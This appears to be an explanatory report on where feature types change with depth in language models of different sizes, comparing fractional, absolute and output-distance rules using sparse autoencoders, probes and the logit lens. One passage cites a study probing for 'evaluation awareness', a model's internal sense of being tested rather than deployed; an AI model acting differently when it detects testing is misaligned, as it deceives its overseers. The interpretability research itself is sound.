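# Do feature types change at the same relative depth in language models of different sizes?

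## Feature types, layers and the rules a transition might follow

A large language model predicts text by passing it through a stack of layers that do different work. Near the input, researchers mostly find parts of the model that respond to single words or pieces of words. Further along they find parts that respond to context and meaning, and near the output, parts that make a particular next word more likely. Researchers have described this rough pattern since 2022, but how it carries over from one model to another is less clear, because models differ greatly in their number of layers. OpenAI's GPT-2 Small has 12 and the larger GPT-2 XL has 48. If the change from words to meaning comes at layer 4 of the small model, it could come at layer 4 of the large one, at layer 16, which is the same relative depth, or at a layer unrelated to either number.

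### Layers and the residual stream

Nearly all current language models are transformers, neural networks that work on a sequence of tokens. A token is a word or a piece of a word. GPT-2, for instance, receives "Libertarian" as "Liber" followed by "tarian", an example from *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* by Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025). The model looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token and carries it from layer to layer. This running vector is the residual stream. Each layer has two parts that write to it: attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that processes each token's vector on its own. Both add their output to the vector rather than overwriting it, so for a given token

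$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + a_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, L$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $a_\ell$ and $m_\ell$ are the outputs of attention and the MLP, and $L$ is the number of layers. After the last layer a fixed matrix, the unembedding, converts $h_L$ into one score for every token in the vocabulary. The scores then become probabilities for the next token.

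According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, a token's vector starts out holding hardly any information beyond which token it is, and at the final layer a single matrix multiplication turns the vector into a prediction. Any change in feature type has to happen between these two points. A transition here means the layer or narrow band of layers where one type of feature gives way to another by some stated measure. Since $h_\ell$ has the same length at every layer, researchers can apply the same measure throughout the model and look for where the result changes.

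### Features and the tools that find them

A feature is a direction or unit in a model's activations that responds to one recognisable property of the text. The simplest candidate is a single MLP neuron. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, showed human evaluators the passages on which randomly chosen neurons fired most strongly. In ordinary transformers, however, the evaluators could quickly find one rule or category behind only about 35% of the neurons. Many of the rest respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has neurons, so most features lie along directions that span many neurons.

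Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) look for such directions without anyone deciding in advance what they should mean. An SAE is a small network that takes an activation vector $x$ from one layer, turns it into a long list $f(x)$ of mostly zero entries, and rebuilds $x$ from that list. In the classic version, training minimises

$$\underbrace{\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2}_{\text{reconstruction}} + \lambda \underbrace{\lVert f(x) \rVert_1}_{\text{sparsity}}, \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

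The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a learned dictionary with far more directions than $x$ has dimensions. One public set for GPT-2 Small has 24,576 directions per layer for a residual stream of 768 dimensions. The reconstruction term keeps the rebuilt vector $\hat{x}$ close to $x$. The sparsity term penalizes every active entry, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without this penalty, the network could use all its entries on every input, and no single entry would need to represent anything in particular.

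Two properties of this set-up affect every comparison across layers or models. First, as *Intrinsic Structure* (2026) points out, the objective involves only one layer's activations. Dictionaries for layers 5 and 6 come from separate training runs, and nothing in the formula lines up their entries. Second, the recipe varies. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) lists three activation functions in the best-known SAEs for GPT-2, Gemma and Llama models: ReLU, which sets negative values to zero; JumpReLU, which sets everything below a learned threshold to zero; and TopK, which keeps only the $k$ largest values. Comparing a Gemma model with a Llama model through these dictionaries therefore also means comparing two kinds of dictionary.

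A dictionary suite is a set of SAEs trained in the same way on many or all layers of a model. The largest collection of suites across model sizes so far is *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), which has SAEs for every layer of five Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

With a suite in hand, one can sort features into types and count them layer by layer, provided that the type has a definition. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, give an unusually exact one for features that respond to a single vocabulary item. They take the 20 tokens on which a feature is most active, with $v_1$ and $v_2$ the two highest activations. The feature counts as a single-token feature if it passes three tests:

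- the gap ratio $(v_1 - v_2)/v_1$ is at least 0.3;
- one token, with its variants, fills at least 60% of the 20 places;
- that token is a complete word and not a fragment.

A feature with top activations of 10 and 6 has a gap ratio of 0.4 and passes the first test. "Context" and "meaning" features have no comparably sharp threshold, and a person or another language model usually has to read the examples and judge which type each feature is.

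To build a probe, the researcher instead picks a property first, then trains a simple classifier, often a linear one, to detect it from the activations of one layer. For example, a probe might be trained to tell whether two sentences use "bank" in the same sense. Training a probe at every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth. High accuracy shows that the property is available at that layer, but not that the model uses it there.

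The logit lens, which needs no training, applies the unembedding to $h_\ell$ at an intermediate layer, skipping the remaining layers, to find which next token scores highest. This assumes that every layer uses the same coordinates as the final one. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) argues that different layers may represent the same thing differently, and trains a separate translation for each layer to correct for this. If the logit lens output is unreadable in the early layers, the model may not have formed a prediction yet, or it may represent the prediction in a different format.

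### The early-middle-late account

Researchers who study image-recognition networks had long known that features change with depth. Elhage and colleagues gave a similar account of language models, though their main aim was to introduce a new activation function, the softmax linear unit. It raised the share of easily interpretable neurons from about 35% to about 60% in models of up to 40 layers. They then browsed through the neurons of four models with 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers.

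Elhage and colleagues found neurons in the early layers that put word pieces together, such as one that fires on the "ing" of "Trend|ing". Other early neurons distinguished between uses of the same token, with three different neurons responding to "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Neurons in the middle layers responded to more abstract features, including one that fires on numbers only when they count people. Late neurons helped turn words back into pieces. One fires on "st" and raises the probability of "rag", which helps to spell out "stragglers". They called the early process "de-tokenizing" and the late process "re-tokenizing". Detokenization is now the usual name for joining word pieces into a representation of the whole word.

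They rightly described all this as "very preliminary". The examples are hand-picked, come from models with an unusual activation function, and rely on the passages where each neuron fires most strongly. They later added a note that such passages reveal little about what a neuron does when it fires weakly. More importantly for this question, they pooled examples from four models of very different depth and gave no layer number for either boundary, so their account is compatible with every rule set out below.

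Based on experiments with several model families, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) later proposed a finer division into four stages in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*: detokenization, feature engineering, prediction ensembling and residual sharpening. The conference version, *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2025), renamed the last stage residual calibration. Anthropic's 2026 paper returns to three parts, with names borrowed from neuroscience: a sensory region, a "workspace" and a motor region. The paper mainly studies Claude Sonnet 4.5 and numbers layers from 0 to 100 regardless of how many a model has. On that scale, the workspace runs from about 38 to about 92.

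### What could stay fixed when a model gets deeper

That 0-to-100 scale is relative depth expressed as a percentage. Relative depth is layer position divided by the number of layers, $\ell / L$, so it runs from 0 at the input to 1 at the output. Conventions differ slightly. McDougall and colleagues call the first layer "layer 0", which shifts every layer number by one. According to *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026), the state at depth 1 also depends on the model and can differ by a normalisation step from the state just before it. In a 12-layer model, a shift of one layer changes relative depth by 0.08, which is enough to obscure a small difference between models.

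Suppose a transition falls at layer 6 of a 24-layer model, counting from 1. Three simple rules predict where it would fall in a 48-layer model of the same family.

| Rule | What stays the same | Prediction for 48 layers | Relative depth there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional | relative depth, 6/24 = 0.25 | layer 12 | 0.25 |
| Absolute | layer number from the input, 6 | layer 6 | 0.125 |
| Output-distance | number of layers still to come, 18 | layer 30 | 0.625 |

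Each rule is somewhat plausible. The fractional rule would hold if a deeper model did the same work as a shallow one in smaller steps, so that each phase took up the same fraction of the layers. *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* (2025) reports a similar pattern. Layers in the first half of the network mostly erase what is already in the residual stream. Near the middle, they switch fairly sharply to strengthening it, and this switch happens at about the same relative depth across model sizes. However, the paper's measure tracks the direction of each layer's update, not what the features respond to.

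The absolute rule suits tasks that take a fixed number of steps. Joining "Liber" to "tarian" is no harder for a large model than for a small one, so there is no obvious reason it should take twice as many layers in a model twice as deep. Similar reasoning about the final layers supports the output-distance rule, since turning a finished prediction into token scores may need only the last few layers. Output distance works poorly as a rule for the whole stack, because a transition 18 layers before the output could not occur in a 12-layer model.

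Different transitions can also follow different rules. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that the first and last layers rotate the hidden state by large angles, close to 90 degrees, while the many layers between them make small and similar changes. If extra depth adds more of those similar layers, the early boundary would stay the same number of layers from the input, and the late boundary would stay the same number from the output. For example, boundaries at layers 4 and 20 of a 24-layer model would be at layers 4 and 44 of a 48-layer model, and the middle would grow from two thirds of the stack to five sixths. Under the fractional rule, the boundaries in the larger model would be at layers 8 and 40.

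Another possibility is that layer count has very little effect, and that architecture or the training recipe (the data, optimiser, normalisation and similar choices) determines where the transitions fall. Comparing models with equal numbers of layers can test this. Among those that Lad and colleagues studied, GPT-2 Medium, Qwen 2.5 0.5B and two sizes of Pythia, a family of models built for research, all have 24 layers. Each of the three rules predicts the same layer for a given transition in all four models. If the transition falls at layer 5 in one and layer 10 in another, layer count can't explain the difference. The cause might be the width of the layers, the training data, or the fact that Pythia runs attention and the MLP in parallel while GPT-2 runs them in sequence.

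### Why the answer matters

Training dictionaries takes a lot of compute, so researchers often train them on only a few layers. *Gemma Scope 2* covers every layer with basic dictionaries but reserves its largest ones for four layers per model, at 25%, 50%, 65% and 85% depth. These are layers 5, 9, 12 and 15 in the smallest model and 16, 31, 40 and 53 in the largest. This choice follows the fractional rule. If the transitions follow another rule, the four dictionaries sample different phases of processing in different models, and a comparison between sizes mixes the effect of scale with the effect of phase. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) defends the habit of training SAEs on middle-to-late layers, on the grounds that earlier work found the most informative features there, but this advice applies to other models only to the extent that those features appear at the same relative depth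 in them.

Much interpretability research also starts on small models because they take less compute, in the hope that the findings will help researchers decide where to look in large ones. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) gives a reason for caution. It uses probes to detect whether a model is processing a test or a real deployment. In the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 2.5, the probe works best at relative depths of 0.96 and 0.97, almost at the output. In the 14- and 32-billion versions, it works best at 0.021 and 0.031, within the first few layers. None of the three rules predicts this shift. When the accuracy curve is nearly flat, small differences in accuracy can move the best layer a long way, but anyone who had trained a probe only at the small model's best depth would still have missed the large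 model's.

Papers use the term "middle layers" without a shared definition. The same layer number can also fall at different relative depths, since layer 12 is the last layer of GPT-2 Small, the halfway point of GPT-2 Medium and a quarter of the way into GPT-2 XL. Using relative depth solves this problem but doesn't settle where the middle ends. A layer at depth 0.8 is inside the workspace in Anthropic's division, but in the late part of a model divided into equal thirds.

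## How to locate a transition and compare models with different layer counts

The fractional, absolute and output-distance rules are all straight lines. If $\ell^*$ is the layer at which a transition falls in a model with $L$ layers, each rule is a special case of

$$\ell^* = a + bL$$

With $a = 0$, the transition falls at the same relative depth, $b$, in every model, which is the fractional rule. With $b = 0$, it falls at layer $a$ in every model, which is the absolute rule. With $b = 1$ and a negative $a$, it falls $-a$ layers before the output. The line is used here because it is convenient for setting out the test, and it isn't a published law. Transitions may not fall on any line, particularly if the training recipe matters more than depth.

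Papers often report only relative depth, which mixes the two constants together:

$$\frac{\ell^*}{L} = b + \frac{a}{L}$$

Unless $a$ is zero, the transition's relative depth changes with the number of layers. For example, if $\ell^* = 2 + 0.25L$, the transition occurs at layer 5 in a 12-layer model (relative depth 0.42) and at layer 14 in a 48-layer model (0.29).

Lombardo, Trimigno and Cagnoni (2026), in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models*, fitted lines of this kind to two boundaries in eight models from the Qwen2.5 and OLMo 2 families. The first boundary had a slope of 0.11 in Qwen2.5 and 0.26 in OLMo 2, so it moved only slightly in deeper models. The second had slopes of 1.00 and 0.88, close to the output-distance rule. They also reported that the three resulting phases averaged about 20%, 59% and 21% of the layers across all eight models. A reader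 who saw only those averages might well conclude that the fractional rule holds.

### How far apart the rules are

Suppose a transition falls at relative depth $r$ in a model with $L_1$ layers, and a second model has $L_2$ layers. The gaps between the predictions for the second model are

$$\text{fractional vs absolute: } r\,|L_2 - L_1| \qquad \text{fractional vs output-distance: } (1-r)\,|L_2 - L_1|$$

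Near the input $r$ is small, so the fractional rule predicts almost the same layer as the absolute rule. Near the output, it predicts almost the same layer as the output-distance rule.

If a transition occurs at layer 20 of a 24-layer model, the fractional rule predicts layer 13.3 in a 16-layer model and layer 26.7 in a 32-layer model. The output-distance rule predicts layers 12 and 28. After rounding, the two rules differ by one layer in each model, which is about the smallest difference anyone can measure. The absolute rule is much easier to test because it predicts layer 20 in both models, and the 16-layer model has no layer 20.

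A loose description of where a transition falls can fit more than one rule. *LayerTracer* (2026) examines Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and reports that a measure of task-specific processing always starts to rise sharply in the second half of the network. It concludes that the required depth grows in proportion to the number of layers. But this result doesn't favor the fractional rule over the output-distance rule, which also puts a transition in the second half of every deeper model if it falls there in a shallow one.

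### From a curve to a layer number

Probes, feature counts and the logit lens all produce a value for each layer. Researchers have to reduce these values to one number, $\ell^*$, and their choice of method can affect $\ell^*$ more than their choice of model.

The simplest way to locate a transition is to take the layer where the curve peaks, but this works badly when the curve has a flat top. Suppose a probe for a yes-or-no property, where chance accuracy is 0.5, has these accuracies in a 24-layer model on two test sets of 1,000 sentences each. Accuracy in the omitted layers lies between the values on either side.

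| Layer | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 14 | 20 | 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First test set | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.921 | 0.917 | 0.918 | 0.88 |
| Second test set | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.918 | 0.917 | 0.922 | 0.88 |

The peak moves from layer 8 to layer 20, or from relative depth 0.33 to 0.83. But no accuracy on the plateau changed by more than 0.004, which is less than the sampling error of nearly 0.01 on 1,000 sentences. Accuracy first passes 0.80 at layer 5 in both rows. A jump in the best layer, such as the one in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, is therefore hard to interpret without the whole curve.

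Jiang (2026, *Refit the Probe*) found an extreme case in small models trained to track how deeply brackets are nested. Probe accuracy was exactly 1.000 at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depended on how the code broke ties. Jiang therefore takes the shallowest layer within half a percentage point of the maximum. In the table above, that rule gives layer 8 both times.

Some curves have several peaks. Henry (2026), in *Geometric Evolution Maps*, measured how well each layer separates sentences that express a concept from sentences that don't, for 17 concepts in 29 models. The curves had an average of 2.21 regions, each around its own peak, and only 113 of the 493 concept-model pairs had a single region. For the other pairs, reporting one peak layer means choosing among several, and the choice could easily differ between a small model and a large one.

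A threshold crossing is steadier, but it depends on how good the model is overall. If a larger model's probe is five points more accurate at every relative depth, its curve crosses 0.80 earlier even though the shape is identical. Setting the threshold halfway between chance and the curve's maximum corrects for some of this. For the invented curve, with chance at 0.50 and a maximum of 0.92, that threshold is 0.71, which the curve passes at layer 4. Half of the maximum alone would be 0.46, which is below chance, and the curve exceeds it at layer 1.

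Researchers don't have to choose a threshold when a transition is a change of sign, because zero is already the boundary between two opposite effects. For example, when layers switch from erasing to strengthening what is in the residual stream, the cosine similarity between a layer's update and the residual stream turns from negative to positive. The curve may cross zero more than once, so researchers still have to specify which crossing marks the transition.

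The weighted mean layer uses the whole curve:

$$\bar{\ell} = \frac{\sum_\ell \ell\, s_\ell}{\sum_\ell s_\ell}$$

where $s_\ell$ is the score at layer $\ell$. Small fluctuations barely affect it. However, if the scores are equal at every layer, $\bar{\ell}$ is $(L+1)/2$, about half depth in any model. A nearly flat curve would then seem to confirm the fractional rule while containing no information about a transition. Subtracting a baseline, or using the gain from each layer to the next as the score, reduces this problem.

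Change-point measures look for the place where a curve bends. *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs* (2026) starts from a curve $g^k$ of how similarly a model represents the same task in different languages at layer $k$. At each layer it measures how much the slope of the curve changes,

$$\Delta^2 g^k = (g^{k+1} - g^k) - (g^k - g^{k-1})$$

and places the boundary at the first layer where this second difference changes sign. For most tasks and languages in Llama-3-8B, that is layer 2. Second differences amplify noise, however. If each point has an independent error of size $\sigma$, the second difference has an error of $\sqrt{6}\,\sigma$, or about $2.4\sigma$, so an early wiggle can produce a sign change. Layer 2 is also close to the first place where the formula can be applied at all.

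Lombardo and colleagues used a more robust method. Their curve rises, levels off and falls. They split it at the midpoint, drew a straight line between the ends of each half, and took the layer where the curve is furthest from the line as the boundary. This avoids derivatives, but it forces one boundary into each half. The estimates still varied by one to three layers depending on the settings.

### The same models under three measures

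*What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?* applies three measures to the same Qwen2.5 models, and its results show how much the choice of measure can matter. The first finds where the cosine similarity of each layer's update changes sign. The other two use the logit lens. The second finds where the KL divergence (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another) between the intermediate and final predictions falls below half its maximum. The third finds where the overlap between the five most likely tokens in each of those predictions first exceeds 0.3. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned models on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, with layers counted from 1. The last two rows are least-squares fits to these results.

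| Model | $L$ | Sign change | Half of maximum KL | Overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 17 | 22 | 24 |
| 7B | 28 | 18 | 26 | 27 |
| 14B | 48 | 28 | 41 | 46 |
| 32B | 64 | 44 | 61 | 62 |
| Slope $b$ | | 0.71 | 1.00 | 1.02 |
| Intercept $a$ | | −3.0 | −4.7 | −2.9 |

In the 14B model, the sign change comes 18 layers before the overlap crossing. The two measures may be detecting different events, in which case "the transition" in this model has no single location. The measures also support different rules. The sign change is roughly compatible with the fractional rule. Its slope is nearly the same on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, but its intercept is about +0.8 there and −3.0 here. Both logit-lens measures have slopes close to 1, as the output-distance rule requires. This evidence is limited, because a transition at relative depth 0.95 in every model would have a slope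 of 0.95, and four models are too few to distinguish 0.95 from 1.

Every rule predicts the same layer for both 28-layer models, yet the logit-lens measures differ between the two models by three and four layers. Something other than layer count, perhaps width or measurement error, shifts these results by more than the one-layer gap in the earlier example.

The paper acknowledges that its measures, especially the logit-lens ones, are somewhat unstable. In a 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained to reason at length, the half-maximum rule gives layer 2 on GSM8K but layers 21 and 25 on the other two test sets. The model seems unlikely to form its prediction 19 or more layers earlier for school maths. An irregularity early in the curve is a more plausible cause of the low GSM8K result.

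### Which models can separate depth from size

Larger models usually have more layers and wider layers. Comparing models of different sizes therefore tests the effect of depth only if layer count does not rise with width and parameter count.

| Family | Number of layers in each model |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Small 12, Medium 24, Large 36, XL 48 |
| Pythia | 70M 6, 160M 12, 410M 24, 1B 16, 1.4B 24, 2.8B 32, 6.9B 32, 12B 36 |
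| Gemma 2 | 2B 26, 9B 42, 27B 46 |
| Llama 3.1 | 8B 32, 70B 80 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B 24, 1.5B 28, 3B 36, 7B 28, 14B 48, 32B 64 |

Pythia is the most useful family for this purpose. According to the model card for EleutherAI's *Pythia-70M*, all eight sizes were trained on the same data in the same order. The 410M and 1.4B models both have 24 layers, but the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions in the 410M model and 2,048 in the 1.4B model. If a transition occurs at a different layer in each, the number of layers is not the reason. The 2.8B and 6.9B models, with 32 layers each, allow the same test.

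The 1B and 1.4B models are the reverse case. Both have a width of 2,048, but the 1B model has 16 layers and the 1.4B model has 24. They are the best pair for isolating depth, although the deeper model also has about 40% more parameters, twice as many attention heads and a lower learning rate. The 1B model has more parameters than the 410M model but fewer layers, so a transition's layer number should fall from 410M to 1B if it increases with depth, and rise if it increases with parameter count.

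Qwen2.5 has a similar irregularity. Qwen's published table lists 28 layers for both the 1.5B and 7B models and 36 for the 3B model. Comparing the 1.5B and 7B models therefore tests the effect of size at constant depth, while the 3B model is smaller than the 7B model but has more layers.

The other three families can't separate the two. In GPT-2, depth, width and parameter count all rise together. Llama 3.1 has the largest difference in depth in the table, which helps to tell the rules apart, but it provides only two points, and a line through two points always fits perfectly. The Gemma 2 models also differ in training. According to *Gemma 2* (2024), Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model's predictions, using 2 and 8 trillion tokens, and trained the 27B model directly on 13 trillion tokens of text. The 9B and 27B models differ by only four layers, so for a transition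 at relative depth 0.83, the fractional and output-distance predictions would be less than one layer apart.

Adding layers of the same width always adds parameters, so two models with different depths can't have both the same width and the same parameter count. A comparison can instead keep the parameter count fixed by making the deeper model narrower. Google trained a wider and a deeper 9B model with equal parameter counts while developing Gemma 2, but the report gives only their average benchmark scores (50.8 for the wider model and 52.0 for the deeper one).

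### Counting layers

Layer numbering matters when a difference of one layer can decide between rules. Common software returns $L + 1$ vectors for each token, starting with the embedding, the vector the model looks up before the first layer. *Linguistic Minimal Pairs Elicit Linguistic Similarity in Large Language Models* (2024) lists the Pythia models with 7, 13, 17, 25, 33 and 37 layers, each one more than in EleutherAI's model card, presumably because it counts the embedding. Lombardo and colleagues list Qwen2.5-1.5B with 27 layers instead of 28, perhaps because their curve compares neighbouring layers and so has one fewer point.

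Papers also differ over whether a layer number refers to the activations before or after that layer. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026), activation layer $\ell$ is the output of block $\ell - 1$, so activation layer 16 comes from block 15. Jiang points out a problem that is easier to miss in Pythia's software, which stores the residual stream before each block and once more after the final normalisation. The last stored vector is therefore the normalised output of the last block. A researcher who trains a probe on that vector and then intervenes on the block's unnormalised output is working with two different quantities.

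A consistent offset does little harm to the fitted line, because numbering every layer one too high raises $a$ by 1 and leaves $b$ unchanged. It affects relative depth more, adding 0.08 in a 12-layer model but only 0.02 in a 48-layer model, and that difference could look like a real trend with size. Henry, for instance, numbers layers from 0 and divides by $L$, which puts the last layer at 0.917 in GPT-2 Small and 0.979 in GPT-2 XL. His method also makes the last region end at the final layer, which he notes pushes his relative depths towards the output.

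### Resolution and the number of models

Even with perfect indexing, relative depth in a model with $L$ layers can only change in steps of $1/L$, and plots can hide these steps. To average models of different depths, *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models* (2026) interpolates each model's curve onto 50 evenly spaced points. For a 12-layer model, most of those points would be interpolated between measured layers. Smooth curves can therefore look alike on a relative axis despite differences of a layer or more.

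The slope also has limited precision. If each transition is known to within one layer, a slope based on two models may be off by as much as $2/|L_2 - L_1|$. This error is 0.25 for Pythia 1B and 1.4B, 0.06 for GPT-2 Small and XL, and 0.04 for the two Llama 3.1 models. In the example with a transition at layer 20 of 24, the fractional slope is 0.83 and the output-distance slope is 1. The difference of 0.17 is smaller than the possible error for the Pythia pair, so the best-controlled comparison can't distinguish the two slopes. The pairs with enough difference in depth also differ in width and parameter count.

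The error in locating a transition may be larger than one layer. In *Emergent Hierarchical Structure in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Dong and Xu (2025) located two boundaries in each of eight Llama and Qwen models. They combined three signals (changes in the activations, in the accuracy of linguistic probes and in attention patterns) and looked for peaks in the total. They then repeated the analysis on 1,000 random resamples of their data, which few other comparisons do. The first boundary fell between 31% and 41% of the way through the four Llama models, but this is weak support for the fractional rule because the 95% intervals were 22 to 59 layers wide. The widest was for the 80-layer Llama-3-70B. Only one of the eight models, Qwen1.5-14B, had intervals narrower than five layers for both boundaries.

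Zhang and colleagues attribute the wide intervals to gradual transitions rather than to a fault in the method. They may be right, but then a single layer number summarizes the transition poorly, and agreement among four such numbers is weak evidence for any rule. Small samples weaken the evidence further. Lombardo and colleagues also had eight models, split between two families, and the four Qwen2.5 sizes in the table of three measures have only three different layer counts.

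## What sparse autoencoders trained on every layer show

To test the fractional, absolute and output-distance rules by counting features, researchers need dictionaries trained in the same way on every layer of several sizes of one model family, and few families have them.

### Which suites exist

An early suite of sparse autoencoders, res-jb, covers all 12 layers of GPT-2 Small. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) released autoencoders for every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but only for selected layers of the 27B model. Llama Scope covers every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, with one sparsity level and two dictionary widths per layer, according to *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). In *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) trained separate autoencoders on every layer except the last in three small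 Pythia models. A newer community suite, the *Gemma-4-E2B SAE Atlas*, covers every layer of one Gemma 4 model.

| Suite | Models covered in full | Directions per layer | Activation function |
|---|---|---|---|
| res-jb | GPT-2 Small | 24,576 | ReLU |
| Lawson and colleagues | Pythia 70M, 160M, 410M (without the last layer) | 64 per dimension of the residual stream | TopK |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma 2 2B, 9B | 16,384 and wider | JumpReLU |
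| Llama Scope | Llama 3.1 8B | 32,768 and one wider set | TopK, converted to JumpReLU |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | 16,384 and 262,144 | JumpReLU |

Only three of these suites include more than one model size, and Gemma 3 covers by far the widest range. McDougall and colleagues used the same learning rate and batch size throughout, and trained each layer's dictionaries towards a target average of 10 or 100 active entries. They also rescaled the activations, which can differ in size by several orders of magnitude between layers, so that the same settings would work everywhere.

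Dictionaries of the same width are still not fully matched across model sizes, because the residual stream has more dimensions in a larger model. A dictionary of 16,384 directions has 7.1 directions per dimension in Gemma 2 2B and 4.6 in Gemma 2 9B. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries have 32 directions per dimension.

### Features that respond to a single word

Cho and colleagues analysed 3.9 million features from GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B and an 8B version of DeepSeek-R1. In GPT-2 Small, 364 features pass their single-token test, including one that responds to "Manhattan" and another that responds to "triangle" and its variants. Layer 0 contains 331 of them (91%), layer 1 contains 17, and no later layer has more than four. The test requires the token to be a complete word. Without that requirement, 4,227 features pass, so the count of 364 leaves out most of the word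 pieces that a model has to join in its early layers.

The concentration in layer 0 is partly due to how the layers are numbered. The GPT-2 Small dictionaries are trained on the residual stream as it enters each layer, so the one for layer 0 receives only the embedding, before attention has added any context. The Gemma Scope dictionaries are trained on the stream as it leaves each layer, so their "layer 0" is one layer later.

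Cho and colleagues contrast GPT-2 Small with Gemma 2 2B, where they find the features spread over layers 0 to 4 and beyond, with 82, 156, 157, 149 and 141 in those five layers. But they used a different detector for Gemma 2 2B. It compares each dictionary direction with all token embeddings and selects the direction if the gap between its closest and second-closest tokens is in the top 1% for that layer. This limits each layer to about 164 of its 16,384 features, and layers 1 to 3 are close to that limit. A concentration as steep as GPT-2 Small's could not appear under this rule, so the contrast between 91% and an even spread is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

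The same detector is more useful for comparing Gemma 2 2B with 9B, because their dictionaries have the same width and come from the same suite. Cho and colleagues publish the count for every layer of both models but don't compare the two profiles. In both, the count is high in the early layers, falls in the middle and rises again near the output. The table compares the layers where this happens, numbered from 0, with the layers each rule predicts from the 2B model.

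| Event | 2B (26 layers) | 9B (42 layers) | Fractional | Absolute | Output-distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count drops below 100 and stays there until the late rise | 13 | 14 | 21 | 13 | 29 |
| Count drops below 70 and stays there until the late rise | 16 | 16 | 26 | 16 | 32 |
| Count rises above 70 again | 22 | 31 | 36 | 22 | 38 |

The drop comes at nearly the same layer number in both models, as the absolute rule predicts. It comes seven to ten layers earlier than the fractional rule predicts, a gap well above the one-layer resolution of most comparisons. The late rise fits none of the rules. It probably involves a different kind of feature. Gemma models use one matrix both to embed tokens and to score them at the output, so a feature that promotes an upcoming word can also pass the test. Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate matrices, shows no late rise, and its last two layers have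 only 13 and 1 features that pass the test. Two models can't establish a rule, and Google trained these two on different amounts of text.

Cho and colleagues also report that single-token features become rarer with size, from 1.48% in GPT-2 Small to 0.47% in Gemma 2 2B and 0.14% in Gemma 2 9B. However, these percentages can't all have been calculated the same way. The GPT-2 Small figure divides the 364 features from all 12 layers by the 24,576 directions of a single layer. Calculated that way, a model's overall percentage can't be lower than its layer 0 percentage, yet Gemma 2 2B has 0.47% overall and 0.50% in layer 0.

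Dictionary width also explains part of the trend. In GPT-2 Small, the share rose from 0.8% with 4 directions per dimension to 1.48% with 32, roughly as the 0.3 power of width. If that relation held across models, the narrower Gemma dictionaries would account for a factor of about 1.6 in the threefold drop from GPT-2 Small to Gemma 2 2B, but only about 1.1 in the further drop to 9B. The falling total shows that the features are scarcer in larger models, but not whether they sit at a different depth.

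### The sharp first step

To measure how much the dictionary changes from one layer to the next, Cho and colleagues took the 50 main directions of variation among each layer's dictionary entries. These directions span a 50-dimensional subspace for each layer. They then computed the average cosine of the angles between the subspaces of adjacent layers, which is 1 if the subspaces coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular.

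| Layers compared | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 | 2 and 3 | 3 and 4 | 4 and 5 | Later pairs (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.23 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.51 |

The first step has a similar score in both models, but the score expected by chance is higher in GPT-2 Small. Two random 50-dimensional subspaces of a $d$-dimensional space score about $0.85\sqrt{50/d}$, which is 0.22 for GPT-2 Small ($d = 768$) and 0.13 for Gemma 2 2B ($d = 2{,}304$). The first two GPT-2 Small dictionaries are therefore barely more alike than random subspaces, while the first two Gemma dictionaries share some structure. Gemma's later scores are also far lower than GPT-2 Small's, so its first score differs much less from the later ones.

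Matching individual features between adjacent layers shows a clearer early change in both models. In GPT-2 Small, 86.8% of layer 0 features have no match in layer 1 with a cosine similarity of at least 0.3, while 16.0% of layer 1 features have no such match in layer 2. In Gemma 2 2B, the share without a match is 82.8% from layer 0 to layer 1, 51.9% from layer 1 to layer 2, and under 5% in later layers.

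At face value, the step comes between layers 0 and 1 in both a 12-layer and a 26-layer model, which fits the absolute rule. The output-distance rule is far off, since a step 11 layers before the output would come more than halfway through Gemma 2 2B. The fractional rule misses by only about one layer, since a step after 1 of 12 layers corresponds to a step after 2.2 of 26.

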